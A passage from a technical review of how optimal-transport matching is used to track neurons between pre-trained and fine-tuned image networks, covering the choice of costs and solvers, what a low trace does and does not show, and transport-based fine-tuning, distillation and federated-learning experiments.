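There is little sign that the noise helped training. On Aircraft100, the transport penalty beat L2-SP by 1.3 percentage points with batches of 64 and by 1.6 points with batches of 96, but was 1.1 points worse with batches of 16. If noisy plans helped, the advantage should have been largest with the smallest batches. Batch size also affects the rest of training, so the comparison does not isolate the plan's effect. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues conclude only that the noise does no visible harm with batches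 as small as 32.

### Which inputs to use

The distance between two neurons depends on the inputs used to measure it. A neuron that detects dogs' ears may barely activate on photographs of aircraft, so those photographs would reveal little about whether it has kept its role. During fine-tuning, the batches come from the new task, and the 3,000 validation examples appear to as well. The traces therefore describe roles on images of aircraft, birds, cars, dogs or food, and could have different values on ImageNet photographs.

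If the inputs mix images from both tasks, the trace depends on an arbitrary choice of proportions. For example, if the squared cost of identity matching is 4 lower per image than that of a swap on the old task, but 1 higher per image on the new one, identity wins whenever more than a fifth of the images come from the old task. Calculating a separate trace for each task would be more informative. Old-task images show whether the original features survive at the same index, and new-task images show whether the neurons that matter for the new task still correspond.

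For convolutional layers, one must also choose how to treat a channel's many spatial positions. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues do not specify what they did. The choice does not arise at the penultimate layer of ResNet-101, where the network has already averaged each channel over the image, but most of their trace curve comes from layers where it does.

Keeping every position preserves information about where a channel responds, which averaging discards. If one channel outputs 4 on the left of an image and 0 on the right, and another does the reverse, their distance is √32, or about 5.7, when both positions count, and 0 after averaging. Averaging can therefore create ties between channels with different roles. Keeping all positions makes each row much longer, but neighbouring positions in one photograph are strongly related, so the 49 positions of a 7-by-7 grid provide much less information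 than 49 separate photographs would.

### Costs based on weights

A cost matrix can also compare weights, which needs no inputs and so has no sampling error of this kind. Singh and Jaggi compared incoming weights, which follow the order of the neurons in the previous layer, so their method has to align that layer first. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes each hidden neuron by its incoming and outgoing weights and minimises the squared distance between these descriptions.

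Activation and weight costs worked about equally well for merging. On the MNIST networks, exact transport gave 96.2% accuracy with activations and 96.6% with weights. Singh and Jaggi point out that weight costs are useful when the data are private, while activation costs need only unlabelled data and make it possible to tailor the matching to chosen classes.

For fine-tuning, the two costs measure different things. Small weight changes in many successive layers can add up to a large change in activations, so a neuron may stay closest to its own earlier weights even after its role has changed. L2-SP makes this more likely by pulling the weights towards their starting values. A weight-based trace near 1 would then be weak evidence that neurons had kept their roles.

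Weights are better suited to following a neuron through training. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) matches each network in a long sequence of sampled weights to the previous one, then combines the permutations. Because each step is small, this can separate real reordering from matches that flip between almost equally good alternatives. The same procedure could be run on checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, but it would find no reordering if two neurons gradually swapped roles, while a comparison of activations at the start and end would find the swap.

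### Choosing a solver

When both layers have the same width, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching. This matching is a permutation, so each neuron is matched either to itself or to a different neuron. A general linear program can also handle layers of different widths. Both methods are exact.

The Sinkhorn algorithm is easier to run in parallel, but how much it blurs the plan depends on the scale of the costs. Euclidean distances computed over 3,000 examples are about 6.8 times as large as those computed over 64. With the same smoothing ε, the larger sample therefore gives a sharper plan, and usually a higher trace when neurons have kept their roles, even if nothing else differs. Dividing the distances by √n, where n is the number of examples, removes this artefact.

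Tuning ε is difficult. In a test on two simple distributions, Xie and colleagues found that Sinkhorn plans were still blurred at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.0001 the algorithm had not converged after 2,000 iterations. IPOT gave nearly the same sharp plan for settings between 0.001 and 0.1.

When Singh and Jaggi merged networks using activation costs, Sinkhorn reduced accuracy only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.8%. Sinkhorn spreads some of a neuron's mass over other neurons, which is fairly harmless in merging because it means averaging a few similar neurons. The trace is much more sensitive to this spreading because it falls whenever mass leaves the diagonal.

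Speed matters most when training needs a new transport plan at every step. Even with IPOT and batches of 64, the transport penalty that Li, Grandvalet and colleagues used took 2.7 times as long as a standard weight penalty. An analysis after training needs only one plan per layer, so speed matters little, and an exact solver avoids doubt about whether an iterative method stopped too early.

### Recovering a known permutation

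One way to check a matching method is to shuffle a network's neurons and see whether the method restores their order. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, ran this test on a small fully connected network, two image classifiers and neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which store a three-dimensional scene in a network's weights. All the methods in the table use weights, and the ranges cover three settings of a temperature parameter.

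| Neurons restored (%) | Small network | VGG11 | ResNet18 | NeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matching | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Horioka and colleagues' method | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OT4P | 100 | 99.6–99.7 | 99.3–99.5 | 14.6–99.2 |
| Progressive OT4P | 34–66 | 75–99 | 55–60 | 1–6 |

Weight matching repeatedly solves an assignment problem for each layer with the Hungarian algorithm. OT4P instead uses gradient descent to search a continuous space that contains the permutations, and takes about 40 minutes per run on VGG11. The progressive version optimises each layer only once, while the layers after it are still out of order. According to Horioka and colleagues, it fails because it never corrects its early errors.

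Matching neurons is easy when one network is an exact copy of the other. Every neuron has a partner at distance zero, and all other partners are further away unless the network contains duplicate neurons. The same holds for activation costs. The correct partner has the same output on every input, so there is no sampling error.

A method that works on shuffled copies may not work on harder cases. Horioka and colleagues also aligned NeRFs trained separately from different random starts, averaged their weights and measured the quality of the resulting images in decibels, where higher is better. Without alignment, the images scored 6.2. OT4P, which had restored 99% of the shuffled neurons at its better settings, scored no higher, at 6.1 to 6.2. Weight matching reached 11.1 and the new method 14.4. Matching by activations did best, at 16.2, but it needed camera views of the scene.

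The output layer is a harder test with a known answer, because the class labels fix the order of its neurons even in separately trained networks. Singh and Jaggi found that almost all the mass in their plan for this layer lay on the diagonal, as it should. This test isn't available when fine-tuning replaces the output layer with one for different classes.

Shuffling a fine-tuned network and matching it to the original would not help either. The shuffle reorders the rows of the cost matrix, and an exact solver reorders the rows of its plan in the same way. Unless there are ties, the share of neurons restored to their original index equals the trace of the plan before shuffling. If the method restored 80% of the neurons, the other 20% could be matching errors or neurons whose roles had changed.

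## Why a low trace need not mean that neurons swapped roles

Even with an exact solver and unlimited images, some neurons could be matched off the diagonal without having swapped roles, because a transport plan must match every fine-tuned neuron to an original one even if no good match exists. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues suggested that the traces in ResNet-101 were low because neurons exchanged roles. Li, Xu and colleagues, who computed a similar ratio for federated learning, caution that it is only a rough guide to how neurons moved.

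### Four ways for two neurons to change

Very different changes can produce the same trace, even with only two neurons. The examples here use arithmetic on invented numbers, not experimental results.

In a true swap, two neurons might have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two inputs before fine-tuning, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) afterward. The distance between matched neurons is 0 under the crossed matching and √2, or about 1.41, under identity matching. Optimal transport therefore picks the crossed matching, which gives a trace of 0, and the neurons have in fact exchanged roles.

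The trace is also 0 if the two neurons are near-duplicates, with activations (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and swap those activations. But each neuron's activations change by only 0.1, so for most purposes the neuron keeps its old role.

Fine-tuning can also replace both roles with new ones. Suppose there are four inputs and each neuron responds to only one of them, with an activation of 1. The two original neurons respond to the first and second inputs, and the two fine-tuned neurons to the third and fourth. The four activation rows are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, so every distance between an original and a fine-tuned neuron is about 1.41. Every transport plan is therefore optimal, and an exact solver could return any trace from 0 to 1. IPOT would spread the mass evenly, giving a trace of 0.5 here and 1/d for a layer of d such neurons.

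That tie disappears if the neurons differ in strength. Let the original activations be 1 and 2 instead, and let each neuron keep its strength while switching to a new input. Identity matching now has a mean Euclidean cost of (√2 + √8)/2 = 2.12, against √5 = 2.24 for the crossed matching. The trace is 1, although neither neuron responds to anything it responded to before. (With the squared cost, the two matchings still tie.)

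Finally, training can mix two roles. Rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which is possible before a ReLU but not after it, because of the negative value. Each neuron's new activations are 0.77 from its old ones, while the crossed matching has a mean cost of 1.31, so the trace is 1. But the cosine similarity between each neuron's old and new activations is only 0.71, which is also their correlation if the activations average zero. With the Euclidean cost, the trace stays at 1 until the rotation reaches about 70.5 degrees, where the similarity is one third, and then drops to 0. A rotation-invariant measure would show no change at any angle.

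| Change | Trace | Mean cost of identity matching | Mean cost of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| True swap | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Swap between near-duplicates | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| New roles, equal strength | anything from 0 to 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

A real layer can contain all of these changes at once, so it helps to compare its trace with the chance level of 1/d, which corresponds to an average of one neuron. The number of neurons that a random permutation leaves in place roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so only about 0.4% of random permutations leave five or more in place. A trace of 0.01 in a layer of 2,048 neurons is very low, but it corresponds to about 20 neurons, which is still far above chance.

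Near-duplicate neurons raise this floor. If a layer consisted of groups of four almost identical neurons, and the matching within each group were random, an average of one neuron per group would stay in place, giving a trace of about 0.25. The trace would also be about 0.25 if a quarter of the neurons had kept their roles and the rest had taken on entirely new ones.

### Small changes among similar neurons

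Trained networks do contain neurons with nearly the same role. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) studied how to restore the order of shuffled neurons. In a VGG-16 image classifier, they picked out two neurons whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 on the inputs they tested, which means the neurons had the same role up to scale. Their incoming weights were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.02.

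The researchers also tried to identify neurons by output. They constructed an input that spread the layer's outputs as far apart as possible and ranked the neurons by their response to it. After 1% more training, this ranking put only 10% of the neurons back in the right place. When they compared incoming weights instead, they recovered every neuron's position even after 2% more training. A trace would probably not fall nearly as far, because a comparison over thousands of images is much less fragile than a ranking based on one input. But the experiment shows that neurons can look largely reordered by output when their weights show no sign of it.

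Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021) study a simplified version of this problem in *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings*. They scatter points at random, move each one by random noise, and ask how many points the least-squares matching pairs correctly. If each point is a neuron whose coordinates are its activations, and no neurons have swapped roles, the share of correct pairs is the trace. They derive one noise threshold for matching without errors and another for keeping the errors to a vanishing share of the points.

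Schwengber and Oliveira (2024) show in *Geometric planted matchings beyond the Gaussian model* that for N points with a fixed number k of coordinates and noise of size σ, the number of unavoidable matching errors grows like N²σᵏ until it levels off at a number proportional to N. For 2,048 neurons, it levels off when σ is about 0.02 if k = 2 and about 0.47 if k = 10, measured in units of the original points' typical spread. These figures ignore constant factors, so they give only a rough scale. Neurons are much more crowded in two dimensions than in ten, so in two dimensions noise of a few percent of that spread is enough to scramble the matching.

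Activation rows have thousands of coordinates, one or more for each image, but their effective number of dimensions may be much smaller because a layer's responses to similar images are strongly related. The problem also occurs in high dimensions. According to *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026), no method can recover even a fixed fraction of the pairs below a critical signal level. If neurons behaved like the random points in that paper, independent drift could take the trace from near 1 to near chance without any neurons swapping roles. Real neurons vary in how distinct they are from their neighbours, so the decline is probably more gradual.

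### Reordering in a residual network

The limits that residual connections place on swapping channels offer a way to test for pure reordering in ResNet-101. Leaving out the final ReLU, a residual unit computes

h_out = g(h_in) + h_in.

The weights inside g can be rearranged to match any reordering of the channels. The second term has no weights, so the function stays the same only if the unit's input and output channels are in the same order.

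The order can change at units that have weights on the shortcut. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule when aligning residual networks, so all skip connections without a shortcut layer share one permutation. The 33 units of ResNet-101 form four stages of 3, 4, 23 and 3 units, and only the first unit of each stage has weights on its shortcut. A pure reordering can therefore use at most four different permutations at the outputs of the units.

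Pure reordering would therefore produce a trace with four flat steps, one per stage. Across the 23 units of the third stage, the trace at the unit outputs would stay constant, except for ties. If it falls within a stage, something besides reordering must have happened. The traces that Li, Grandvalet and colleagues found tended to stay level or fall with depth, so it matters where they fall. Their comparison of the 19th unit with the penultimate layer cannot show whether the drop occurs within a stage. The 19th unit is in the third stage and the penultimate layer follows the fourth, so two different permutations could explain the difference in trace.

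The constraint applies only to changes that preserve the function, and fine-tuning changes the function, so two channels could in principle trade contents partway through a stage. If they carry the values 3 and 1 for one image, a unit would have to add −2 to the first and 2 to the second, and do the equivalent for every other image. The unit would have to learn to compute the difference between the two channels to cancel what the shortcut carries forward, which is a lot to learn for no obvious benefit. Inside a unit, the traces of the first two layers could still rise and fall freely.

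### Can training exchange two neurons?

If two neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same inputs and error signal. Their gradients are therefore equal, and every update keeps them identical unless something like dropout treats them differently. Two neurons swapping weights along a straight line would become identical at the midpoint, and plain gradient descent could not separate them again.

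However, two neurons can swap places without ever having the same weights. If each neuron had only one weight, the two weights would have to be equal at some point during the swap. With two weights, neurons at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) can swap by each moving halfway round the unit circle in the same direction, staying a distance of 2 apart throughout. Real neurons have hundreds or thousands of weights, so they can also swap without meeting.

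How much the loss rises along such a path is a separate question. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, construct one path explicitly. They move the incoming weights of two neurons together in small steps and retrain all the other weights after each step. Once the incoming weights are equal, they shift the outgoing weights until these are equal too, keeping their sum fixed so that the output doesn't change. At this "permutation point", swapping the two neurons' indices doesn't change the network, and the path then retraces its steps with the indices swapped.

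At a permutation point, two neurons merge, so the network is equivalent to one with one fewer neuron. The gradient there is zero, and the point is either a local minimum or a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The loss at that point depends on which two neurons merge, and in a toy network with five hidden neurons, some pairs merged at a lower loss than others. Brea and colleagues also prove that every other permutation of the layer can be reached from the same point without any further rise in loss, so all of them can be reached through the lowest-loss merger.

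Removing one neuron from a wide layer has little effect. Anokhin and Yarotsky (2020), in *Low-loss connection of weight vectors*, use this to reorder the neurons of a network with one hidden layer. They swap two neurons at a time by moving their weights along a straight line. In their model, each of n neurons contributes only about 1/n of the output, so the output changes slightly during a swap and returns to its original value once the swap is complete. The loss therefore stays low throughout, even if the full reordering moves every neuron.

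Gradient descent won't necessarily swap neurons, even though a swap is possible and, in a wide layer, may raise the loss only slightly along the way. A completed swap leaves the loss unchanged, so the symmetry itself doesn't favor one. The L2-SP penalty discourages swaps. If D is the distance between two neurons' weights, counting all the inherited ones, exchanging them raises the penalty by αD², because each neuron moves a distance D and the penalty is α/2 times the sum of the squared distances. The two VGG-16 neurons with matching outputs had nearly unrelated incoming weights, so exchanging their weights would add a large L2-SP penalty. But a slight change in their activations could be enough to switch which neuron is matched to which.

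Sharma and colleagues provide evidence on whether neurons change places during training. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found the permutation that best aligned the two finished networks. They then applied that permutation to checkpoints from earlier in training. The error barrier, the largest extra error rate on the straight line between the two networks' weights, was 3 to 8 percentage points at every checkpoint, compared with around 70 for the finished networks without alignment. If many neurons had changed places after an early checkpoint, the final permutation should have failed there, unless both networks happened to make corresponding exchanges. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) finds that fully connected networks, once permuted, lie in the same loss valley even before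 training.

A second measurement by Sharma and colleagues shows that a low trace can come from poor matching rather than from neurons swapping roles. At each checkpoint, they computed a new permutation by matching weights and counted the share of neurons that it sent to the same index as the final permutation did. This share is the trace of the product of the two permutation matrices, divided by the number of neurons. It was lower early in training and in the higher layers. However, the final permutation gave a much smaller barrier at the early checkpoints than the permutations computed there, so those early permutations were poor matches. They still did better on the matching algorithm's own criterion, because they brought the weights closer together.

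These networks learned a single task from scratch, and learning a new task with a new classification layer could disturb neurons more. The barrier test would also miss a modest number of swaps between unimportant neurons. Even so, the evidence makes large-scale role swapping an unlikely default explanation for a low trace.

### Checks to report with a trace

A few extra numbers would separate most of these explanations, and the cost matrix already contains some of them. For the neurons off the diagonal, one can report the mean distance to their own former selves, to the neurons they were matched with, and to a random original neuron. Three invented layers with the same trace show how to read these distances:

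| Distance to former self | Distance to matched neuron | Distance to random neuron | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | Roles moved to other indices |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 10.0 | Small changes among similar neurons |
| 9.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 | New roles |

The difference between the first two columns is the cost gap to identity matching. A large gap means the off-diagonal matches explain something that identity matching cannot. The second and third columns show whether the matched partner is a good match. These distances are also worth computing for neurons on the diagonal, because a rotation or a completely new role can leave the trace at 1.

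A random neuron is too weak a baseline for the matched distance, because the solver chooses the best of many possible partners and will find a slightly closer one by luck. One stricter baseline is to shuffle the order of the images for one network and solve the matching again. Shuffling keeps each neuron's average and strength but destroys any real correspondence. If the actual matches are hardly closer than the shuffled ones, they are not meaningful.

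Matching neurons by their weights is a further check. The weight-matching method that Sharma and colleagues used comes from *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022). If neuron 5 has taken neuron 9's place, its incoming and outgoing weights should resemble neuron 9's old weights, allowing for any reordering in the neighbouring layers. Agreement between the two methods on the same off-diagonal pairs would be strong evidence of exchange. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since a neuron's role can change while its own weights barely move. Sharma and colleagues also found that weight matching relies heavily on the largest weights and is generally less robust than activation matching.

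Cosine similarity ignores scale. When De Sousa Trias and colleagues rescaled weights in a network, it stopped detecting pedestrians even though the cosine similarity was still 1. They recommend also checking the length of each neuron's weight vector.

The check that needs the most compute is to fine-tune again from the same pre-trained weights, with a different image order and a new random classification layer, and then count how many of the neurons that land off the diagonal in the first run have the same partner in the second. If near-duplicates come in pairs and flip at random, about half will. A share close to 1 means that the off-diagonal matches are reproducible, but it does not prove that neurons swapped roles. Because both runs start from the same weights, they may give a neuron the same new role and therefore the same poor partner. Comparing the two fine-tuned networks directly would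 reveal this, because the neuron would be much closer to its counterpart in the other run than to any neuron in the original network.

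## Training experiments that fix or free the neuron correspondence

Researchers can test whether holding neurons in place helps or hurts by changing how a network is trained. A trace can't show this, since it compares two versions of a network. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues fine-tuned networks with penalties that either hold each neuron to its original role or let neurons trade roles. In federated learning, Li, Xu and colleagues gave every neuron a fixed signal that marks its position.

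### Three penalties with different plans

The penalties that Li, Grandvalet and colleagues compared all have the form α Σ P_ij M_ij and differ only in the plan P. The last column gives each penalty, with α = 1, for the earlier three-neuron example in which neurons 1 and 2 swapped roles:

| Penalty | Plan | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1/d in each diagonal cell | 3.52 |
| Uniform | 1/d² in every cell | 3.27 |
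| Optimal | the cheapest plan, recomputed at every step | 1.00 |

Like L2-SP, the identity penalty matches each neuron to itself, but it compares activations instead of weights, so the weights can change without penalty as long as each neuron's output stays the same. The optimal-plan penalty is also zero when the original neurons reappear in a different order.

The uniform penalty instead pulls every neuron towards all the original neurons at once, and therefore towards the middle of the original layer. On its own, it would give all the neurons the same activations. The penalty is already above zero before fine-tuning starts, because the original neurons differ from one another. It preserves a rough summary of the old representation but not the roles of individual neurons.

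Li, Grandvalet and colleagues hold the optimal plan fixed when calculating the gradient, even though the plan depends on the activations. This is faster and numerically more stable than differentiating through the solver, and the envelope theorem justifies it. Suppose the identity matching of two neurons has a total distance of 3.0 and the crossed matching 3.2. If one of the distances in the identity matching rises by 0.1, that matching still has the smaller total, so the plan stays the same and the minimum rises by exactly 0.1. Ignoring the plan's dependence on the activations therefore gives the correct gradient. The approximation fails only at a tie, where the optimal plan is about to switch.

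With the plan fixed and one-to-one, the gradient for fine-tuned neuron i is

α (A_i − T_π(i)) / (d ‖A_i − T_π(i)‖),

where π(i) is the original neuron that the plan assigns to it. The fraction has length 1/d whatever the distance, so a neuron that has moved far feels the same pull as one that has barely moved. The identity penalty has this property too. L2-SP, by contrast, pulls harder the further a weight has moved. The formula breaks down at a distance of zero, where every neuron starts under the identity and optimal plans, so the code needs a numerical safeguard there.

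### Accuracy on five tasks

Li, Grandvalet and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-101 five times for each penalty and task. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the randomness of training and the initial weights of the new classification layer. Cross-validation chose α from five values between 0.0001 and 1. The activation penalties applied to the penultimate layer and the 19th residual unit, which had worked better than the 9th or 29th. The table gives mean test accuracy in percent:

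| Penalty | Aircraft100 | Birds200 | Cars196 | Dogs120 | Foods101 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.95 | 80.64 | 90.21 | 69.53 | 86.85 | 82.18 |
| Weight decay | 83.64 | 80.57 | 90.51 | 69.79 | 86.86 | 82.27 |
| L2-SP | 83.94 | 81.10 | 90.73 | 77.05 | 87.15 | 83.99 |
| Identity | 83.44 | 82.25 | 90.40 | 77.15 | 86.88 | 84.02 |
| Uniform | 84.74 | 81.53 | 91.49 | 71.40 | 86.90 | 83.21 |
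| Optimal plan | 85.19 | 82.37 | 91.29 | 77.43 | 87.06 | 84.67 |

(The published mean for no penalty is 82.18, although the five figures in that row average 82.24.)

The identity penalty and L2-SP have almost the same mean, which Li, Grandvalet and colleagues take as a sign that fixing the correspondence has much the same effect on activations as on weights. The optimal-plan penalty beat the identity penalty on every task, by 0.65 points on average. More than 80% of that gain comes from Aircraft100 and Cars196, where the differences are 1.75 and 0.89 points. Both differences are well outside the variation between runs, since the four results have standard deviations of at most 0.45 points. The difference of 0.12 points on Birds200 is within that variation.

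On Dogs120, the optimal plan stays close to the identity, as the traces showed, so the two penalties are nearly the same and give nearly the same accuracy. The uniform penalty was about six points worse. Preserving individual roles clearly helps on this task, which also accounts for most of L2-SP's advantage over no penalty.

### Does the gain come from neurons changing places?

Li, Grandvalet and colleagues interpret the advantage of the optimal plan as a benefit of letting neurons exchange roles. The advantage could also come from restricting the network less. The identity plan is one of the plans available to the solver, so for the same activations and the same α, the optimal-plan penalty can never exceed the identity penalty.

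Tuning α separately for each penalty partly solves this problem, since a larger α can offset a smaller penalty. But the five values of α are a factor of ten apart, and no single α can offset a difference that varies from neuron to neuron. If a neuron develops an entirely new role, the looser penalty's solver can match it to whichever original neuron minimizes the total penalty, while the identity penalty still measures its distance from its own original version. The looser penalty therefore gives that neuron more freedom even if no other neuron takes over its old role.

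Results with the uniform penalty support this explanation. This penalty tracks no neurons, yet it achieved about three-quarters of the optimal plan's gain over identity on Aircraft100 and did slightly better than the optimal plan on Cars196. On those two tasks, much of the benefit seems to come from not holding each neuron to its old role, whether or not it is assigned a new one. On Foods101, the traces also fell below one, but the gain over identity was only 0.18 points and all six methods were within 0.3 points of each other, so this task adds little evidence either way.

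The results for different batch sizes on Aircraft100 give some support to matching:

| Batch size | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 82.92 | 83.69 | 83.44 | 82.94 | 83.15 |
| Uniform | 81.48 | 83.95 | 84.74 | 83.79 | 83.36 |
| Optimal plan | 82.31 | 84.60 | 85.19 | 84.60 | 83.55 |

The optimal plan beat the uniform one at all five batch sizes, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, so matching individual neurons probably helps beyond just loosening the correspondence. Its lead over identity was less consistent. The lead was largest at the standard batch size of 64 and shrank to 0.4 points at 128, while at 16 the optimal plan trailed identity by 0.6 points. Noisy plans could explain the result at 16, but not the smaller lead at 128, where the plans should be more accurate.

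An identity penalty with some slack would help separate the two explanations. It would be zero until a neuron had moved a set distance from its former role, which would loosen the constraint without letting neurons exchange roles. If it closed the accuracy gap on Aircraft100 and Cars196, there would be little reason to think that exchanges had raised accuracy.

### Later tests of L2-SP

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of the three plans, but two later papers retested L2-SP. Both are relevant to why a looser penalty might help on aircraft and cars.

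Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, ran the same hyperparameter search for L2-SP and ordinary weight decay. Compared with weight decay, L2-SP reduced the error rate from 16.8% to 13.9% on dogs but only from 10.1% to 9.6% on cars, and it raised the error slightly on aircraft, from 13.0% to 13.3%. Li and colleagues argue that staying near the pre-trained weights is less useful when the new images are unlike those in ImageNet.

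They also found that the best effective learning rate varied widely between datasets. This is the learning rate divided by one minus the momentum, a setting that carries part of each update into the next. For ResNet-101, the best value was 0.001 on dogs, 0.05 on birds, 0.5 on cars and 1.0 on aircraft. On cars and aircraft, the network evidently does better when it can move far from its starting point. A penalty that restricts this movement less would then have an advantage, even if no neurons swapped.

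Some of the benefit of L2-SP and the identity penalty on Dogs120 may come from counteracting steps that were too large. The lowest learning rate that Li, Grandvalet and colleagues tried was 0.005 with momentum 0.9, an effective rate of 0.05, which is 50 times the best value for dogs in the later paper. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues reached an error of 10.1% on dogs with a low effective rate and no penalty, better than their L2-SP result, though under different training conditions. That error may be misleadingly low, because the standard dogs test set consists of photographs from ImageNet's training set. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues avoided this overlap by testing on ImageNet validation images.

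Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, used a different network, Inception v4. Compared with ordinary weight decay, L2-SP on all the inherited layers raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.5% on Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects that resembles ImageNet. It lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 94.4% on cars and from 93.8% to 93.3% on aircraft. Applying L2-SP only to the lower layers removed the drop on aircraft and nearly all of it on cars. This suggests that the upper layers need to move, but it doesn't show whether their neurons exchange roles or learn new ones.

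The optimal-plan penalty scores 0.68 points higher than L2-SP on average but takes 2.7 times as long to run. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine estimate that L2-SP adds less than 1% to the arithmetic in each step.

### Distillation, where no identity matching exists

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Neuron 17 of the student has no inherent relation to neuron 17 of the teacher, and the two layers may differ in width. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues used their transport penalty to train a ResNet-56 student from a ResNet-1001 teacher on CIFAR-10. The student reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for standard distillation (which copies only the teacher's output probabilities), 93.8% for the uniform plan and 93.6% without a teacher. On CIFAR-100, a student half as wide did slightly better with standard distillation (71.0%) than with the transport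 penalty (70.6%). In *Fixing the Teacher-Student Knowledge Discrepancy in Distillation* (2021), Han, Gao and colleagues tested on ImageNet whether index order matters. Accuracy was 67.52% when channels were paired in their default order, 67.57% in a random order and 68.35% with one-to-one matching by correlation, so the default order was no better than a random one. *Matching Guided Distillation* (2020), by Yue, Deng and Zhou, also matches channels before comparing them, and alternates between updating the matches and the weights. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for attention heads in language models, where aligning matched heads helped more than aligning whole layers, and aligning random heads made results worse.

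### Position-aware neurons

*Fed2* (2021) argues that clients, the participants in federated learning, may learn the same features in different orders, which would undermine index-by-index averaging. The argument shows that the orders can differ, but not how often training makes them differ. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that earlier papers had asserted this misalignment without measuring it.

Their position-aware neurons discourage reordering with a fixed signal. In a layer of J neurons, neuron j normally outputs f(s_j), where s_j is its weighted sum of inputs plus a bias. A position-aware neuron outputs f(s_j e_j) instead, with

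e_j = 1 + A sin(2πTj/J).

The strength A and the number of cycles T are the same for every client and stay fixed during training. With the default values A = 0.1 and T = 1, the signal varies between 0.9 and 1.1 across the layer. Another version adds A sin(2πTj/J) to the sum. Both versions apply only to hidden layers.

The ReLU network from the beginning, with activations 1 and 3 and outgoing weights 2 and 1, shows the effect. If the signals at its two positions are 1.1 and 0.9, the output is 2·1.1·1 + 1·0.9·3 = 4.9. If the neurons swap places along with all their weights, the signals keep their positions, and the output becomes 1·1.1·3 + 2·0.9·1 = 5.1. Without the signals, the output would be 5 in both orders.

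However, training can undo the difference. If it multiplies the incoming weights of the neuron that moved to position 1 by 0.9/1.1, and those of the other neuron by 1.1/0.9, the output returns to 4.9 for this input and matches the original output for every other input. In the additive version, adjusting the biases can make the same correction. The signal therefore prevents exact reordering but still allows reordering with a small adjustment. It influences the order by making one order easier to reach than another during training.

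Li, Xu and colleagues found that the signal slightly reduced accuracy in ordinary training on a single dataset, but raised it by about 1 to 2 points on average in federated learning. On CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.5%. The gain doesn't prove that neurons had been out of place, because the same signal enters every client's gradients and could keep their updates similar for reasons unrelated to neuron order. The researchers did find that the clients' weights diverged less.

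### How many neurons move out of place?

Li, Xu and colleagues also matched neurons by their activations. They trained a shared model with 10 clients for 20 rounds, then let one client train it further on its own data. They ran 500 test images through the model before and after this local training and found the one-to-one matching of neurons with the smallest total Euclidean distance. The share of neurons matched to themselves, which is the same quantity as the trace, was higher with position-aware neurons than without them.

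That comparison slightly favours the signal. Two near-duplicate neurons at different positions receive different signals, so their activations differ in scale and the solver can distinguish them more easily. This could move some of the transport mass onto the diagonal even if the signal had no effect on where roles ended up.

The researchers warn that a value such as 0.062 does not represent the actual permutation during training. Taken literally, it would mean that local training had moved about 94% of the neurons. In the last two convolutional layers of one of their networks, which have 256 channels each, 0.062 is about 16 channels on the diagonal, compared with one expected by chance.

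A separate experiment by Li, Xu and colleagues gives a far smaller number. They divided CIFAR-10 almost evenly among the clients, so that little would make neurons drift apart, and deliberately shuffled neurons during local training. Each shuffle went through a layer and, with probability 0.1 at each position, swapped the neuron there with a randomly chosen later one. They increased the expected number of shuffles until accuracy fell to the level they had measured with very unevenly divided data and no shuffling. This took an average of 0.2 shuffles per client, which corresponds to about 3.8% of neurons out of place.

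The 3.8% is an average over very different clients. With 0.2 expected shuffles per client, about 82% of clients have none, while a single shuffle displaces roughly 18% of a layer. Real drift would presumably be spread more evenly, and the two patterns may not damage the averaged model equally.

The calibration also assumes that misplaced neurons cause all of the accuracy loss. But clients with different mixtures of classes pull the shared weights in different directions even if every neuron stays in place, and that alone can reduce accuracy. This would make the 3.8% estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, because the artificial swaps often exchange unrelated neurons. If real swaps mostly involve similar neurons, each does less harm, and it would take more of them to cause the same loss.

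The two figures come from different settings, so their ratio has no precise meaning. The calibration data were divided more unevenly than the data in the matching test, which should have caused more misplacement. Since a few random swaps did so much damage, averaging would probably not work if most neurons had really changed places. Most of the off-diagonal matches therefore probably did not reflect neurons changing places.

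### A later test with frozen weights

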